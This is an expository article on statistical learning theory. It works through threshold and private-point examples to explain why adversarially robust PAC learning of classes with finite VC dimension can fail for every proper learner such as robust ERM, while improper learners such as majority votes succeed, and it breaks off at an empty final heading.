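# Why adversarially robust learning can require predictors from outside the hypothesis class

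## Learning a class, and learning it robustly

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how to get from a finite set of labelled examples to a rule that labels new cases correctly. In its standard problem, binary classification, a learner receives examples (such as medical images that a doctor has labelled as showing a certain abnormality or not) and outputs a classifier, a function that gives one of two labels to every possible input. In adversarially robust classification, the classifier must still give the right label after someone has altered the input slightly. Deep learning made this requirement pressing. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, cites imperceptible noise that fools image recognition systems and small stickers on traffic signs that fool self-driving cars.

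The standard way to learn an ordinary classifier is to fix a set of candidates in advance and pick the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. If any method can learn the set, this one can. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that in the robust problem, for some sets, every method that picks from the set fails, while a learner that may choose a classifier outside the set succeeds. One small example can introduce most of the definitions needed to state this precisely.

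### Ordinary learning, with a threshold on a line

Let the inputs be real numbers and the labels +1 and −1. A threshold classifier h_a labels x as +1 if x ≥ a and −1 otherwise. The set of all threshold classifiers, one for each real number a, is an example of a *hypothesis class*, a fixed set H of classifiers. The learner is judged against the best classifier in H.

Each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its label, drawn independently from a probability distribution D that the learner does not know. In the running example, D picks x uniformly between 0 and 10 and attaches the label +1 exactly when x is at least 5. The *risk* of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a fresh pair from D. The classifier h_5 has risk 0, and h_6, which mislabels everything from 5 up to 6, has risk 0.1.

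A *sample* is a finite list of such pairs. For example, take six pairs with label −1 at 1, 2 and 4.5, and label +1 at 5.5, 7 and 9. *Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) outputs a member of the class with the fewest mistakes on the sample. Every threshold above 4.5 and up to 5.5 makes no mistakes here, so ERM may return any of these, and the risk of its choice is at most 0.05.

Six examples happened to be enough for that. To find how many are enough in general, we can consider two stretches of the line, one just to the left of the true threshold and one just to its right, each with probability ε. If the sample has a point in each stretch, then any threshold that fits the sample lies within them and has risk at most ε. All m sample points miss a given stretch with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance of missing at least one of the two is therefore at most 2e^(−εm), which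 is at most δ once m is at least ln(2/δ)/ε. For a risk of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, 37 examples are enough. The argument doesn't assume that x is uniform.

A class is *PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if there is a learner and a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution D on which some member of the class has zero risk, m(ε, δ) examples from D are enough for the learner to return a classifier of risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size may depend on the class, ε and δ, but not on D. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) discusses the class of all convex polygons in the plane, for which no such sample size exists. Efficient learning is still possible there if the sample may grow with the number of edges of the polygon to be learned.

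### VC dimension, and why ERM is enough

Thresholds and polygons differ in how freely each class can label a finite set of points. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of assigning labels to them, some member of the class produces exactly that assignment. The *VC dimension* d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinite if there is no largest one. Thresholds shatter any single point but no pair, because no threshold labels the left point +1 and the right point −1, so their VC dimension is 1. Intervals on the line have dimension 2, axis-parallel rectangles in the plane have dimension 4, half-spaces in n dimensions have dimension n + 1, and convex polygons have infinite dimension.

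By a classical theorem, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, and ERM then learns it. Blumer and colleagues built their proof on earlier work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and gave an explicit sample size that suffices for any rule returning a member of the class consistent with the sample. It is the larger of (4/ε)·log(2/δ) and (8d/ε)·log(13/ε), with logarithms to base 2. For thresholds at the same accuracy and confidence as before, this comes to 562 examples instead of 37, because the formula depends on the class only through d.

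ERM works because of *uniform convergence*, which means that with enough data, training error is close to risk for all hypotheses in the class at once. For one fixed classifier, this follows from a quantitative form of the law of large numbers, in which the chance that its error rate on m examples differs from its risk by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). But ERM chooses its classifier based on the sample, so the guarantee has to cover every classifier it might choose, and a class can have infinitely many.

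Finite VC dimension solves this problem. On m points, a class of dimension d produces at most about (em/d)^d of the 2^m possible label patterns once m is larger than d + 1. Thresholds produce m + 1, which is 101 patterns on 100 points. The true risk also depends on inputs outside the sample, so the standard proof compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size, and only patterns on 2m points matter. The number of patterns grows polynomially with m, while the chance of a bad estimate for each one shrinks exponentially, so the product goes to zero.

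Suppose every classifier in the class has training error within ε/2 of its true risk. Then the classifier that ERM returns has risk at most its training error plus ε/2. Its training error is no higher than that of the best classifier in the class, which is at most the best classifier's risk plus ε/2. So the risk of ERM's classifier is within ε of the best in the class.

This argument holds even if no member of the class has zero risk. Theorists call the case where some member has zero risk *realizable*, and the case without that assumption *agnostic*. In the agnostic case, the learner's risk only has to come within ε of the best member's. Finite VC dimension is enough for both, but the required sample size grows like 1/ε² in the agnostic case and like 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, in the realizable case.

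Conversely, if a class has infinite VC dimension, no learner can learn it, whatever kind of classifier the learner outputs. For any m, the class shatters some set of 2m points. Let D be uniform over these points, with labels chosen by coin flips. A sample of m examples covers at most half of the points and carries no information about the labels of the rest, since the class contains a classifier for every labelling of them. On average the learner mislabels at least a quarter of the points, so for some labelling its risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

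### Inputs that move at test time

In robust learning, an adversary can replace each input x with any member of its *perturbation set* U(x). In the running example, U(x) is the interval from x − r to x + r, and the calculations below take r = 1. For images, U(x) is often the set of all images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than some small amount. The learner knows U. Montasser and colleagues require only that U(x) is never empty, so it may be infinite and have any shape.

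The *robust risk* of a classifier is the probability that a random example has at least one allowed perturbation that the classifier gets wrong:

R_U(h; D) = Pr over (x, y) from D [ h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ]

The adversary chooses a point in U(x) after seeing h, and it succeeds if h misclassifies any point there. If U(x) contains only x, the robust risk equals the ordinary risk.

For thresholds the formula becomes concrete. A positive example at x is safe when the whole interval around it lies at or above a, which means x ≥ a + r. A negative example is safe when x < a − r. Hence

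R_U(h_a; D) = Pr[y = +1 and x < a + r] + Pr[y = −1 and x ≥ a − r]

The threshold at 5 has ordinary risk 0, but it is not robustly correct on positives from 5 to 6 or negatives from 4 to 5, so its robust risk is 0.2. Moving the threshold to 5.5 increases the robust risk from positives by as much as it reduces the robust risk from negatives. The total is 0.2 for every threshold a between 4 and 6, and higher outside that range (0.3 at a = 7, for instance).

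No classifier of any kind has robust error below 0.2 on this distribution. Each x between 3 and 5 has label −1, and x + 2 has label +1. The adversary can move both points to x + 1. A classifier gives x + 1 only one label, so it fails on at least one point in each pair. These failures cover at least 2 of the 10 units of the line.

The natural robust counterpart of ERM is *robust empirical risk minimization*, or RERM, which outputs a member of the class with the fewest training examples that have a misclassified perturbation. For a sample S of m pairs,

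RERM(S) = a member h of H that minimizes (1/m) · Σ_i max over z in U(x_i) of 1[h(z) ≠ y_i]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If several members tie, RERM may return any one of them, as Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, spell out.

On the six-point sample with r = 1, each example puts a condition on the threshold a. The negatives at 1, 2 and 4.5 require a > 2, a > 3 and a > 5.5. The positives at 5.5, 7 and 9 require a ≤ 4.5, a ≤ 6 and a ≤ 8. No threshold meets all six conditions. Thresholds in (3, 4.5] or (5.5, 6] violate only one, so RERM returns one of these, with a robust training error of 1/6. Every threshold that ordinary ERM would return fits the sample perfectly but violates two of the conditions.

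RERM is the idealized form of *adversarial training*, in which practitioners train a neural network on perturbed examples chosen to fool it. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, treats such methods as heuristics that implement RERM.

### What it means to learn robustly

Robust PAC learnability is defined like ordinary PAC learnability, with robust risk in place of risk. In the realizable setting, some member of H has robust risk 0, and the learner must output a classifier with robust risk at most ε. The agnostic setting makes no assumption about D, and the learner's robust risk must be at most ε above the lowest robust risk in H. In both settings, the guarantee must hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and the same sample size m(ε, δ) must suffice for every distribution the setting allows.

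Robust realizability is a stronger assumption than ordinary realizability. The running distribution is realizable because h_5 has risk 0, but it is not robustly realizable because the best robust risk is 0.2. If D never produced an x between 3 and 7, thresholds between 4 and 6 would have robust risk 0, so the problem would be robustly realizable. Robust realizability requires a gap between the two labels wide enough to allow for the adversary's perturbations, and a predictor in the class that stays correct under them.

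RERM learns thresholds robustly, just as ERM learns them in the ordinary sense. If we shift every positive example left by r and every negative example right by r, then h_a makes a robust mistake on an original example exactly when it makes an ordinary mistake on the shifted one. RERM on the original sample is therefore ERM on the shifted sample, and the classical theorem applies with d = 1.

For a general class, the analysis uses the *robust loss class*, which contains one function per hypothesis, indicating for each example whether the hypothesis errs on some perturbation of it. According to Montasser's thesis, if this class has finite VC dimension, training and true robust error converge uniformly, and RERM succeeds with a sample size on the order of that dimension plus log(1/δ), divided by ε². In ordinary classification, the corresponding loss class always has the same VC dimension as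 H, so finite d is enough for ERM to succeed. Shifting the data gives the same equality for thresholds. But Montasser and colleagues point out that robust learning cannot, in general, be rewritten as ordinary learning of some modified class, so finite d no longer guarantees that RERM succeeds.

The adversary acts only at test time. The training pairs are drawn independently from D, and the learner receives each x unperturbed with its true label. In the running example, the adversary may move an input from 4.5 to 5.5 just before the classifier labels it, but cannot add a false pair such as (9, −1) to the training sample. Corrupted training data is a separate problem, with models such as malicious noise and data poisoning, and results about one problem do not automatically apply to the other.

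### Proper and improper learners

A *proper learner* always outputs a member of the hypothesis class. An *improper learner* may output any classifier. ERM and RERM are proper by construction. Majority voting is the usual way to leave a class, and intervals on the line give an easy picture of it. Suppose three classifiers label as positive the intervals from 0 to 4, from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4. Their majority vote is positive from 0 to 1 and again from 3 to 4, with a negative stretch between, and no single interval does that. (Thresholds are too simple for this. The majority vote of three thresholds is the middle one.)

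An improper learner may output a predictor outside H, but it is still judged against the best predictor in H. For intervals, it has to match the robust risk of the best interval, up to ε, and not that of the best majority vote of intervals, which might be much lower. Enlarging H to contain all the majority votes would also let the learner output them, but it would then have to match the best vote.

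In ordinary classification, allowing improper learners doesn't change which classes are learnable, because ERM is proper and succeeds whenever any learner does. Improper learners can reduce the sample size by a logarithmic factor. They can also reduce computation, which is why Blumer and colleagues let a learner choose hypotheses from a different class than the one it was trying to learn.

Unlike standard PAC learning of classes with finite VC dimension, robust learning can require an improper learner. Montasser and colleagues proved that, for some hypothesis class of VC dimension at most 1 and some perturbation set, no proper learner can robustly PAC learn the class, even in the realizable setting. They also proved that an improper learner can robustly PAC learn every class of finite VC dimension, against every perturbation set, in both the realizable and agnostic settings.

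## Why robust empirical risk minimization can fail

ERM works in ordinary classification because a class of finite VC dimension produces few patterns of mistakes on a sample. For RERM to work in the same way, the class must also produce few patterns of robust mistakes, but a class of VC dimension 1 can produce every possible pattern of them.

### The robust loss class

The member of the robust loss class that corresponds to a hypothesis h is the function

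ℓ_h(x, y) = max over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y]

The robust risk of h is the average of ℓ_h over the distribution D, and its robust training error is the average of ℓ_h over the sample. RERM picks an h whose ℓ_h has the lowest sample average, and it succeeds if the robust loss class has finite VC dimension.

In ordinary classification, U(x) contains only x, so the labels that h gives to the m sample points determine all m losses. This is why the loss class has the same VC dimension as H. If the adversary can move inputs, the loss on x_i depends on the label that h gives to every point of U(x_i), which may be infinite. A VC dimension of d limits H to about (en/d)^d label patterns on n points, but this bound grows with n and is not finite when n is infinite.

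Robust empirical risk minimization works for thresholds because one point in each perturbation set U(x) determines the robust loss of every threshold. That point is the left end for a positive example and the right end for a negative one. In other classes, different hypotheses can err at different points of the same U(x).

### A simple class with a rich loss class

Montasser and colleagues proved that for every m, there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 whose robust loss class has VC dimension at least m. In their construction, U(x) is a ball of fixed radius around x.

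Let x_1, ..., x_m be points whose perturbation sets U(x_1), ..., U(x_m) do not overlap. Each of the 2^m strings b of m bits gets one hypothesis h_b. For every position i where b has a 1, h_b gets a private point in U(x_i) that is not one of x_1, ..., x_m and that no other hypothesis uses. The hypothesis labels its private points −1 and everything else +1.

For m = 2, this construction fits on the line with r = 1. Let x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 6, so that U(x_1) runs from 1 to 3 and U(x_2) from 5 to 7. The string 10 needs a private point near x_1, say 1.5, and 01 needs one near x_2, say 5.5. The string 11 needs one near each, say 2.5 and 6.5, and 00 needs none. In this table, the four middle columns give the labels of the private points, and the last two give the robust losses.

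| Hypothesis | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | Loss on (2, +1) | Loss on (6, +1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h_00 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| h_10 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| h_01 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| h_11 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Every hypothesis labels every point outside the four private ones +1, so a shattered pair would have to come from those four. Every hypothesis gives 2.5 and 6.5 the same label, which rules out that pair. No hypothesis labels both points −1 in any of the other five pairs. The class shatters single points but no pairs, so its VC dimension is 1.

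The last two columns contain all four combinations of 0 and 1. The robust loss class therefore shatters the two examples (2, +1) and (6, +1), so its VC dimension is at least 2.

The same checks work for any m. Every hypothesis gives equal labels to two private points of the same hypothesis, and no hypothesis labels two private points of different hypotheses both −1, so the class shatters no pair. The loss of h_b on (x_i, +1) is 1 exactly when h_b has a private point in U(x_i), so the loss equals the i-th bit of b. The 2^m strings therefore give 2^m different loss patterns, and the loss class shatters the m examples.

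The class has a low VC dimension because no two of its hypotheses err at the same point. The robust loss on an example x_i depends only on whether a hypothesis errs somewhere in U(x_i), not on where. Two hypotheses with no mistake in common can therefore have the same robust loss on one example and different losses on the next, which lets the class produce every pattern of robust losses across the examples.

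### How many perturbations the construction needs

Half of the 2^m strings have a 1 in position i, so U(x_i) must contain 2^(m−1) private points, which is more than half a million for m = 20. A ball in Euclidean space has infinitely many points, so it can contain enough private points for any m.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents a version of the construction that replaces the single points in each perturbation region with 2^(m−1) private sets. With so many sets in one region, each can take up only a small part of it. If robust loss is defined to ignore errors on a small share of the perturbations, the private sets no longer count as errors, and the VC dimension of the loss class falls back to 1. The construction therefore depends on the adversary being able to find very rare mistakes.

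Now suppose that U(x) never contains more than k points. The construction can continue only while 2^(m−1) is at most k, so it reaches m of about 1 + log₂ k. No other construction can do much better, by a counting argument that *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) uses. Suppose the loss class of some H with VC dimension d shatters m examples. Their perturbation sets contain at most km points in total, and the labels that h gives to these points determine all m losses. To produce 2^m loss patterns, H must produce at least 2^m label patterns on km points. Finite VC dimension allows about (ekm/d)^d of them, so

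2^m ≤ (ekm/d)^d

The left side grows exponentially with m and the right side only polynomially, so m can be at most on the order of d·log k. For d = 1, n points can have at most n + 1 patterns. With k = 1,000, the condition becomes 2^m ≤ 1,000m + 1, which holds only up to m = 13. The private-point construction reaches m = 10 with the same k, so it is close to the worst possible.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, credit the d·log k bound on the loss class to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. The main result in Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, is a bound on sample size, and it has a much worse dependence on k. Up to constants, it is

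(1/ε²)·(k·d·log^(3/2+α)(k·d) + log(1/δ)), for any α > 0

An earlier bound on the sample size covered only finite hypothesis classes and grew like 1/ε⁴. The new bound is still roughly linear in k, because the learner treats the problem as a game against the adversary and may output a combination of hypotheses. Montasser and colleagues explain that the analysis has to control the robust loss of all weighted averages of members of H, although the same sample size also suffices for robust empirical risk minimization (RERM).

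Montasser and colleagues reduced the dependence on k to roughly log k in 2019, but they used an improper learner and did not know whether RERM could match it. The bound on the loss class shows that it can, because RERM succeeds with a sample size on the order of (d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε² if the loss class has VC dimension of order d·log k. For some classes, the sample size of every proper learner must grow by at least a factor of log k.

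Even log k can be large when k is astronomically large. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If the adversary may raise or lower each by up to 8 brightness levels, there are up to 17^3,072 perturbed images, and log₂ k is about 12,600. The number of examples needed for the guarantee is still finite, but it may be thousands of times as many as the ordinary guarantee requires.

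Some loss classes stay small even when U(x) is infinite. For linear classifiers in n dimensions, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) bounds both VC dimensions by n + 1 if the perturbations form a closed, convex set symmetric around the original input. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that proper learning works under a similar finiteness condition, and expresses the belief that most natural classes meet it.

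### RERM choosing badly

A rich loss class is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that RERM returns a bad classifier. Three points on the line are enough to give an example where it does. With r = 1 as before, let x_1 = 2, x_2 = 6 and x_3 = 10. The class has three hypotheses, and h_i labels everything +1 except the point x_i + 0.5, so each h_i errs only near x_i.

Let D produce 2 and 6 with probability 1/2 each, always with the label +1. Since D never produces 10, h_3 has robust risk 0 and the problem is robustly realizable. Suppose the learner sees one example, (2, +1). This rules out h_1, because the adversary can move 2 to 2.5. Both h_2 and h_3 have zero robust training error, and RERM may return either. If it returns h_2, the adversary can move 6 to 6.5, so the robust risk is 1/2.

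All three hypotheses label 2, 6 and 10 correctly, so they have zero ordinary error on this distribution. Testing them on any number of unperturbed examples would not separate h_2 from h_3. The learner knows H and U, so it can work out exactly where each hypothesis is vulnerable, but it doesn't know whether D ever produces a 6.

More data solves this case. The chance that n examples all land on the same point is 2^(1−n), or 1 in 512 for n = 10, and once the learner has seen both points, RERM must return h_3. For RERM to fail on larger samples, we need hypotheses that err near many points at once, which the private-point construction provides. We build it on 2m points and let D be uniform over them, with every label +1. After m examples, at least m points are still unseen, and some h_b errs near every unseen point and near no seen one. This h_b has zero robust training error, so RERM can return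 it, but its robust risk is at least 1/2, while the hypothesis with no private points has robust risk 0.

Here the class and the distribution both grow with the sample size, but with a different perturbation set, a single class and distribution can make RERM fail at every sample size. Let the inputs be the points (s, t) of the unit square, and let the adversary change t to any value between 0 and 1 but not change s. For every finite set F of numbers between 0 and 1, choose a distinct height t_F above 0. (There are enough heights because there are no more finite sets of real numbers than real numbers.) The hypothesis h_F labels a point −1 if its height is t_F and its s is not in F, and +1 otherwise. The class consists of every h_F and the hypothesis g that labels every point +1.

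The class again has VC dimension 1. No hypothesis assigns the label −1 to points at two different heights. At any one height, only one hypothesis uses the label −1, so two points at that height receive at most two combinations of labels.

Let D pick s uniformly, set t = 0 and attach the label +1. For any n training examples, let F be the set of their s values. Then h_F has robust training error 0. But a new example has an s outside F with probability 1, and the adversary can then move it up to height t_F, where h_F labels it −1, so the robust risk of h_F is 1. Such a hypothesis exists for every sample of every size, and RERM can return it. The ordinary risk of h_F is 0, because every hypothesis labels the bottom edge of the square +1.

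Practical results had already suggested that robust error might generalize worse than ordinary error. Montasser and colleagues cite earlier findings of large gaps between robust training error and robust test error where the ordinary gap was small. They also cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues about telling apart two overlapping Gaussian clouds in n dimensions, where ordinary learning needs only a constant number of examples but robust learning needs at least on the order of √n/log n. In the unit square, by contrast, no amount of data is enough to make every choice allowed by RERM a good one.

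### Learning without uniform convergence

Classes like the one on the square may still be robustly learnable, even though uniform convergence fails for them. All the earlier guarantees for robust generalization that Montasser and colleagues knew of relied on uniform convergence, and in ordinary classification a loss class of infinite VC dimension makes learning impossible. But Montasser and colleagues place robust learning within Vapnik's broader framework of "general learning", where uniform convergence is not necessary and a rule other than ERM may succeed where ERM fails.

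The class on the square shows how large the difference can be. Its loss class has infinite VC dimension, because for any finite list of positive examples with different s values, and any subset of them, some h_F errs robustly on exactly that subset. Yet the rule that always returns g learns the class without any examples. g makes a robust mistake only on examples labelled −1, and every other hypothesis makes a robust mistake on those too, because it labels some point on each vertical line +1. So g has the lowest robust risk in the class for every distribution, realizable or not, and the rule is proper because g is in the class.

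RERM fails on the square because it may break ties badly. The hypothesis g always has the lowest robust training error, so a version of RERM that prefers g would always succeed. The private-point construction doesn't rule out proper learning for a similar reason, since a proper learner can always output the hypothesis with no private points, which is robust at every point.

The three-point class has no such hypothesis. A proper learner that has seen only the example at 2 can't tell whether the rest of the data lies at 6 or at 10. It must choose h_2 or h_3 (or h_1, which is worse), and whichever it chooses, one of the two distributions gives it a robust risk of at least 1/2. The lower bound for all proper learners extends this argument to every sample size, using a class in which every hypothesis is vulnerable at some point.

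## Why no proper learner can succeed

Every proper learner that has seen only one example can fail on the class on the points 2, 6 and 10. Montasser and colleagues extend this result to any number of examples. For each m, their Lemma 3 gives a class of VC dimension at most 1 on which every proper learner with m examples can fail. Their Theorem 1 combines these classes into a single one for which no sample size is enough for a proper learner.

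### Defeating m examples

The construction uses 3m points, the *centres*, spaced far enough apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. The private-point class on these centres has one hypothesis for each string of 3m bits, with a private point wherever the string has a 1. The class H_m consists of the hypotheses whose strings contain exactly m ones.

Each member of H_m is vulnerable at exactly m centres and robustly correct at the other 2m. The VC dimension is still at most 1, because discarding hypotheses cannot create new label patterns. The discarded hypotheses include the one with no private points, which was robust everywhere. H_m has 3 members for m = 1, 15 for m = 2 and about 30 million for m = 10. For m = 1, it is the class on 2, 6 and 10.

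For every set T of 2m centres, let D_T be the uniform distribution over T, with every label +1. The member of H_m whose vulnerable centres are the m centres outside T has robust risk 0 on D_T, so the problem is robustly realizable for every T.

A proper learner receives m examples from D_T. It may use H_m, the perturbation sets and the fact that the data come from some D_T. The labels give no information, since they are all +1. The learner must output a hypothesis whose m vulnerable centres lie outside T, but its sample contains at most half of T.

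With m = 2 there are six centres. Suppose the sample contains the first and second. T contains these and two of the other four, so there are six possibilities for T. If the learner picks the hypothesis that is vulnerable at the third and fourth centres, its robust risk is 0 if T contains neither of them, 1/2 if T contains both, and 1/4 in the four cases where T contains one. The average over the six possibilities is 1/4, and by symmetry it is the same if the hypothesis is vulnerable at any other two unseen centres.

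The general argument also averages over T. Pick T at random from all sets of 2m centres, and then draw m examples from D_T. Consider one particular sample S, and let s be the number of different centres in it, which is at most m. Every T that contains these s centres produces S with the same probability, (1/2m)^m, and no other T can produce it. So, given S, all sets T that contain its centres are equally likely. Each unseen centre then belongs to T with probability

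(2m − s)/(3m − s) ≥ 1/2

where the inequality holds because s is at most m.

The learner's output depends only on S, and perhaps on its own coin flips. Each vulnerable centre of that output lies in T with probability at least 1/2 if it is unseen, and with certainty if it is in the sample. On average, then, at least m/2 of the m vulnerable centres lie in T. D_T gives each of them probability 1/(2m), so the average robust risk is at least

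(m/2) · 1/(2m) = 1/4

(The published proof writes this step as if all the vulnerable centres were unseen. A learner that accepts a vulnerable centre inside its sample only does worse, so the bound stands.)

The bound of 1/4 is an average over both T and the sample, so for at least one T the average over samples alone is at least 1/4. Let p be the probability that the robust risk exceeds 1/8 for this T. The risk is at most 1 when it exceeds 1/8, and at most 1/8 otherwise, so

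1/4 ≤ p · 1 + (1 − p) · 1/8

which gives p ≥ 1/7. This proves Lemma 3: for every proper learner, some distribution on which a member of H_m has robust risk 0 gives the learner a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

For large m, the m examples cover about 0.79m different centres, and even the best proper learner has a robust risk close to 0.27 for almost every choice of T and sample.

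This proof uses the same method and the same constants, 1/8 and 1/7, as the classical proof for infinite VC dimension. In the classical proof the learner is not given the labels of the unseen points, whereas here it is given that every label is +1 but not which points occur. An improper learner does not need the list of points, because it can label everything +1.

### One class for every sample size

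H_m makes proper learners fail when they have m examples, but a learner with many more will have seen almost all of T. To get a single class that works for every sample size, Montasser and colleagues place infinitely many groups of centres in the same space. Group X_m has 3m centres, and no two centres have overlapping perturbation sets, even across groups. They build H_m on X_m for every m and take the union of these classes.

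Without a further change, this union would be easy to learn. Members of H_1 have no private points near the centres of X_2, so a learner that received an example from X_2 could output any member of H_1 and have robust risk 0. To prevent this, Montasser and colleagues make every member of H_m label the centres of all other groups −1, so it is wrong on those centres even when they are not perturbed.

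Call the resulting class H. To see that its VC dimension is still at most 1, we need to know which hypotheses give which labels:

- The members of H_i label a centre of X_i +1, and all other members of H label it −1.
- Only the hypothesis that owns a private point labels it −1.
- Every member labels all remaining points +1.

For every kind of pair, at least one of the four combinations of labels is missing.

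| Pair | What never occurs | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any point, and a point that is neither a centre nor private | −1 on the non-centre, non-private point | Every member labels that point +1 |
| Two centres of one group | Different labels | Every member gives a group's centres the same label |
| Centres of two groups | Both +1 | No hypothesis belongs to both groups |
| Two private points with one owner | Different labels | The owner labels both −1, and everyone else labels both +1 |
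| Two private points with different owners | Both −1 | No hypothesis owns both |
| A private point and a centre of the same group | Both −1 | The private point's owner labels that centre +1 |
| A private point and a centre of another group | −1 on the private point and +1 on the centre | The private point's owner labels that centre −1 |

Montasser and colleagues do not list the case of a private point paired with a centre of the same group, but the table shows that this pair causes no problem.

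Take any proper learner and any sample size m, and draw the data from D_T for a set T of 2m centres in X_m. If the learner outputs a predictor from another group's class, that predictor's robust risk is 1. If it outputs a member of H_m, the averaging argument applies. Outputs from other groups can only raise the average, so for some T the robust risk still exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Robust PAC learning with ε = δ = 1/8 allows a failure probability of at most 1/8, so no sample size m is enough.

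This proves that H has VC dimension at most 1 and that no proper learner can robustly PAC learn it in the realizable setting (Theorem 1). The agnostic setting includes every realizable distribution, so proper learning fails there too.

If no perturbation set has more than k points, the groups in the construction again have to stop, at an m of about 0.36·log₂ k for large k. Every proper learner still needs more than that many examples, which is why the lower bound for finite perturbation sets has a factor of log k.

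### Why more data can still help

Robust PAC learnability and Theorem 1 put the sample size and the distribution in a definite order. H would be properly learnable if the following held:

A hypothesis class is properly robustly learnable if some proper learner has, for every ε and δ, a sample size m that guarantees robust risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ for every realizable distribution D.

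Montasser and colleagues prove the following:

For every proper learner and every sample size m, there is a realizable distribution on which the learned predictor's robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The distribution is chosen last, so it may depend on m. The proof therefore doesn't produce a single distribution on which a learner fails at every sample size. RERM eventually succeeds on every D_T, because once the sample contains all 2m centres in T, only one member of H has zero robust training error, and its robust risk is 0.

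A given centre of T is still unseen after n examples with probability (1 − 1/(2m))^n, which is at most e^(−n/(2m)), so 2m·ln(2m/δ) examples contain all of T with probability at least 1 − δ. For m = 1,000 and 95% confidence, that is about 21,200 examples. Reaching a moderate robust risk takes far fewer examples, because RERM can err only on centres it has not seen. For the same m, the expected share of unseen centres falls to 1/8 after about 4,200 examples.

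A proper learner on X_1000 therefore fails with 1,000 examples and does reasonably well with a few times as many. On X_1000000 the sample sizes are about a thousand times larger or more, and they keep growing with the group. The first example reveals which group the data come from, so a learner that could decide when to stop collecting data could estimate how much it needed. But PAC learning requires a sample size that depends only on the class, ε and δ, and no such size is enough for a proper learner on every group.

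Some descriptions of the theorem are easy to misread on the role of sample size. Montasser and colleagues introduce it by writing that RERM and other proper rules do not ensure low robust risk "even with an unbounded number of samples". Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, write that such rules may fail "even when trained on an arbitrarily large number of samples". Both statements are true if they mean that no sample size chosen in advance is always enough, but false if they mean that a proper learner gains nothing from more samples when the distribution is fixed. The theorem itself is unambiguous because the formal definitions in the 2019 paper fix the sample size before the distribution.

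The failure on the unit square came from bad tie-breaking on one fixed distribution. Here RERM learns each D_T given enough samples, however it breaks ties, but no proper learner has a sample size that works for all distributions.

### The missing predictor

Every hypothesis that a proper learner may output from H_m is vulnerable somewhere, but the rule that labels every point +1 is not. That rule has robust risk 0 on every D_T, and on every other distribution that is robustly realizable for H. Each member of H labels only countably many points −1, while a ball contains uncountably many points, so no member can label an entire perturbation set −1. Every member therefore makes a robust mistake on every example whose true label is −1. If some member has robust risk 0, the distribution produces only the label +1, and the constant rule is always right.

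But the constant rule is not in H, because every member labels the centres of the other groups −1. A majority vote of members can still produce the same labels on a group. Any three different members of H_m all label the group's centres +1, and at least two of them label each of its private points +1, because no two share a private point. Their majority vote therefore has robust risk 0 on every D_T in X_m, although each of the three may have a robust risk of up to 1/2.

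H contains no good substitute for such a vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a proper robust learner exists for every class with finite VC dimension and a finite projection number, which measures how closely a class can imitate majority votes of its own members. The projection number of H must therefore be infinite.

In the 2026 paper on bagging, Montasser describes the same effect for classes of finite VC dimension d. The expected robust risk of a single RERM classifier need not go to zero as the sample size n grows. But suppose we train RERM on many independent samples, and for each new example the adversary picks the perturbation that the largest fraction of the resulting classifiers get wrong. Averaged over new examples, that fraction shrinks roughly like d/n. Most of the classifiers may err somewhere in the perturbation set, but they seldom err at the same point, and an adversary needs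 a single point that fools most of them to change the majority vote.

Adding the constant rule to H would raise the VC dimension from 1 to 2. The published proof does not include this result, but it follows from the construction. Given one centre from X_1 and one from X_2, members of H_1 label them +1 and −1, members of H_2 label them −1 and +1, members of H_3 label both −1, and the constant rule labels both +1. All four combinations occur, so the enlarged class shatters the pair.

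H together with the constant rule cannot shatter three points. If it did, H alone would produce at least seven of the eight label patterns on those points, because the constant rule adds at most one. Each labelling of the first two points appears in two of the eight patterns, and at most one pattern is missing, so H would produce all four labellings of those two points. That would contradict its VC dimension of 1.

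In the enlarged class, the constant rule has the same role as g on the unit square, so a proper learner can always return it without seeing any data. Adding this one hypothesis makes a class that no proper learner can learn trivial to learn properly, even though it raises the VC dimension. Enlarging the class never helps an improper learner, which could already output any classifier.

RERM can still fail on the enlarged class if it returns the constant rule only when no other hypothesis fits the sample equally well. On data from D_T, some member of H_m always fits perfectly, so this version never returns the constant rule. The averaging argument then applies as before, so for every m there is a D_T on which its robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Good tie-breaking would make RERM succeed here, but the original class contains no good hypothesis to choose.

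### Is the class too artificial?

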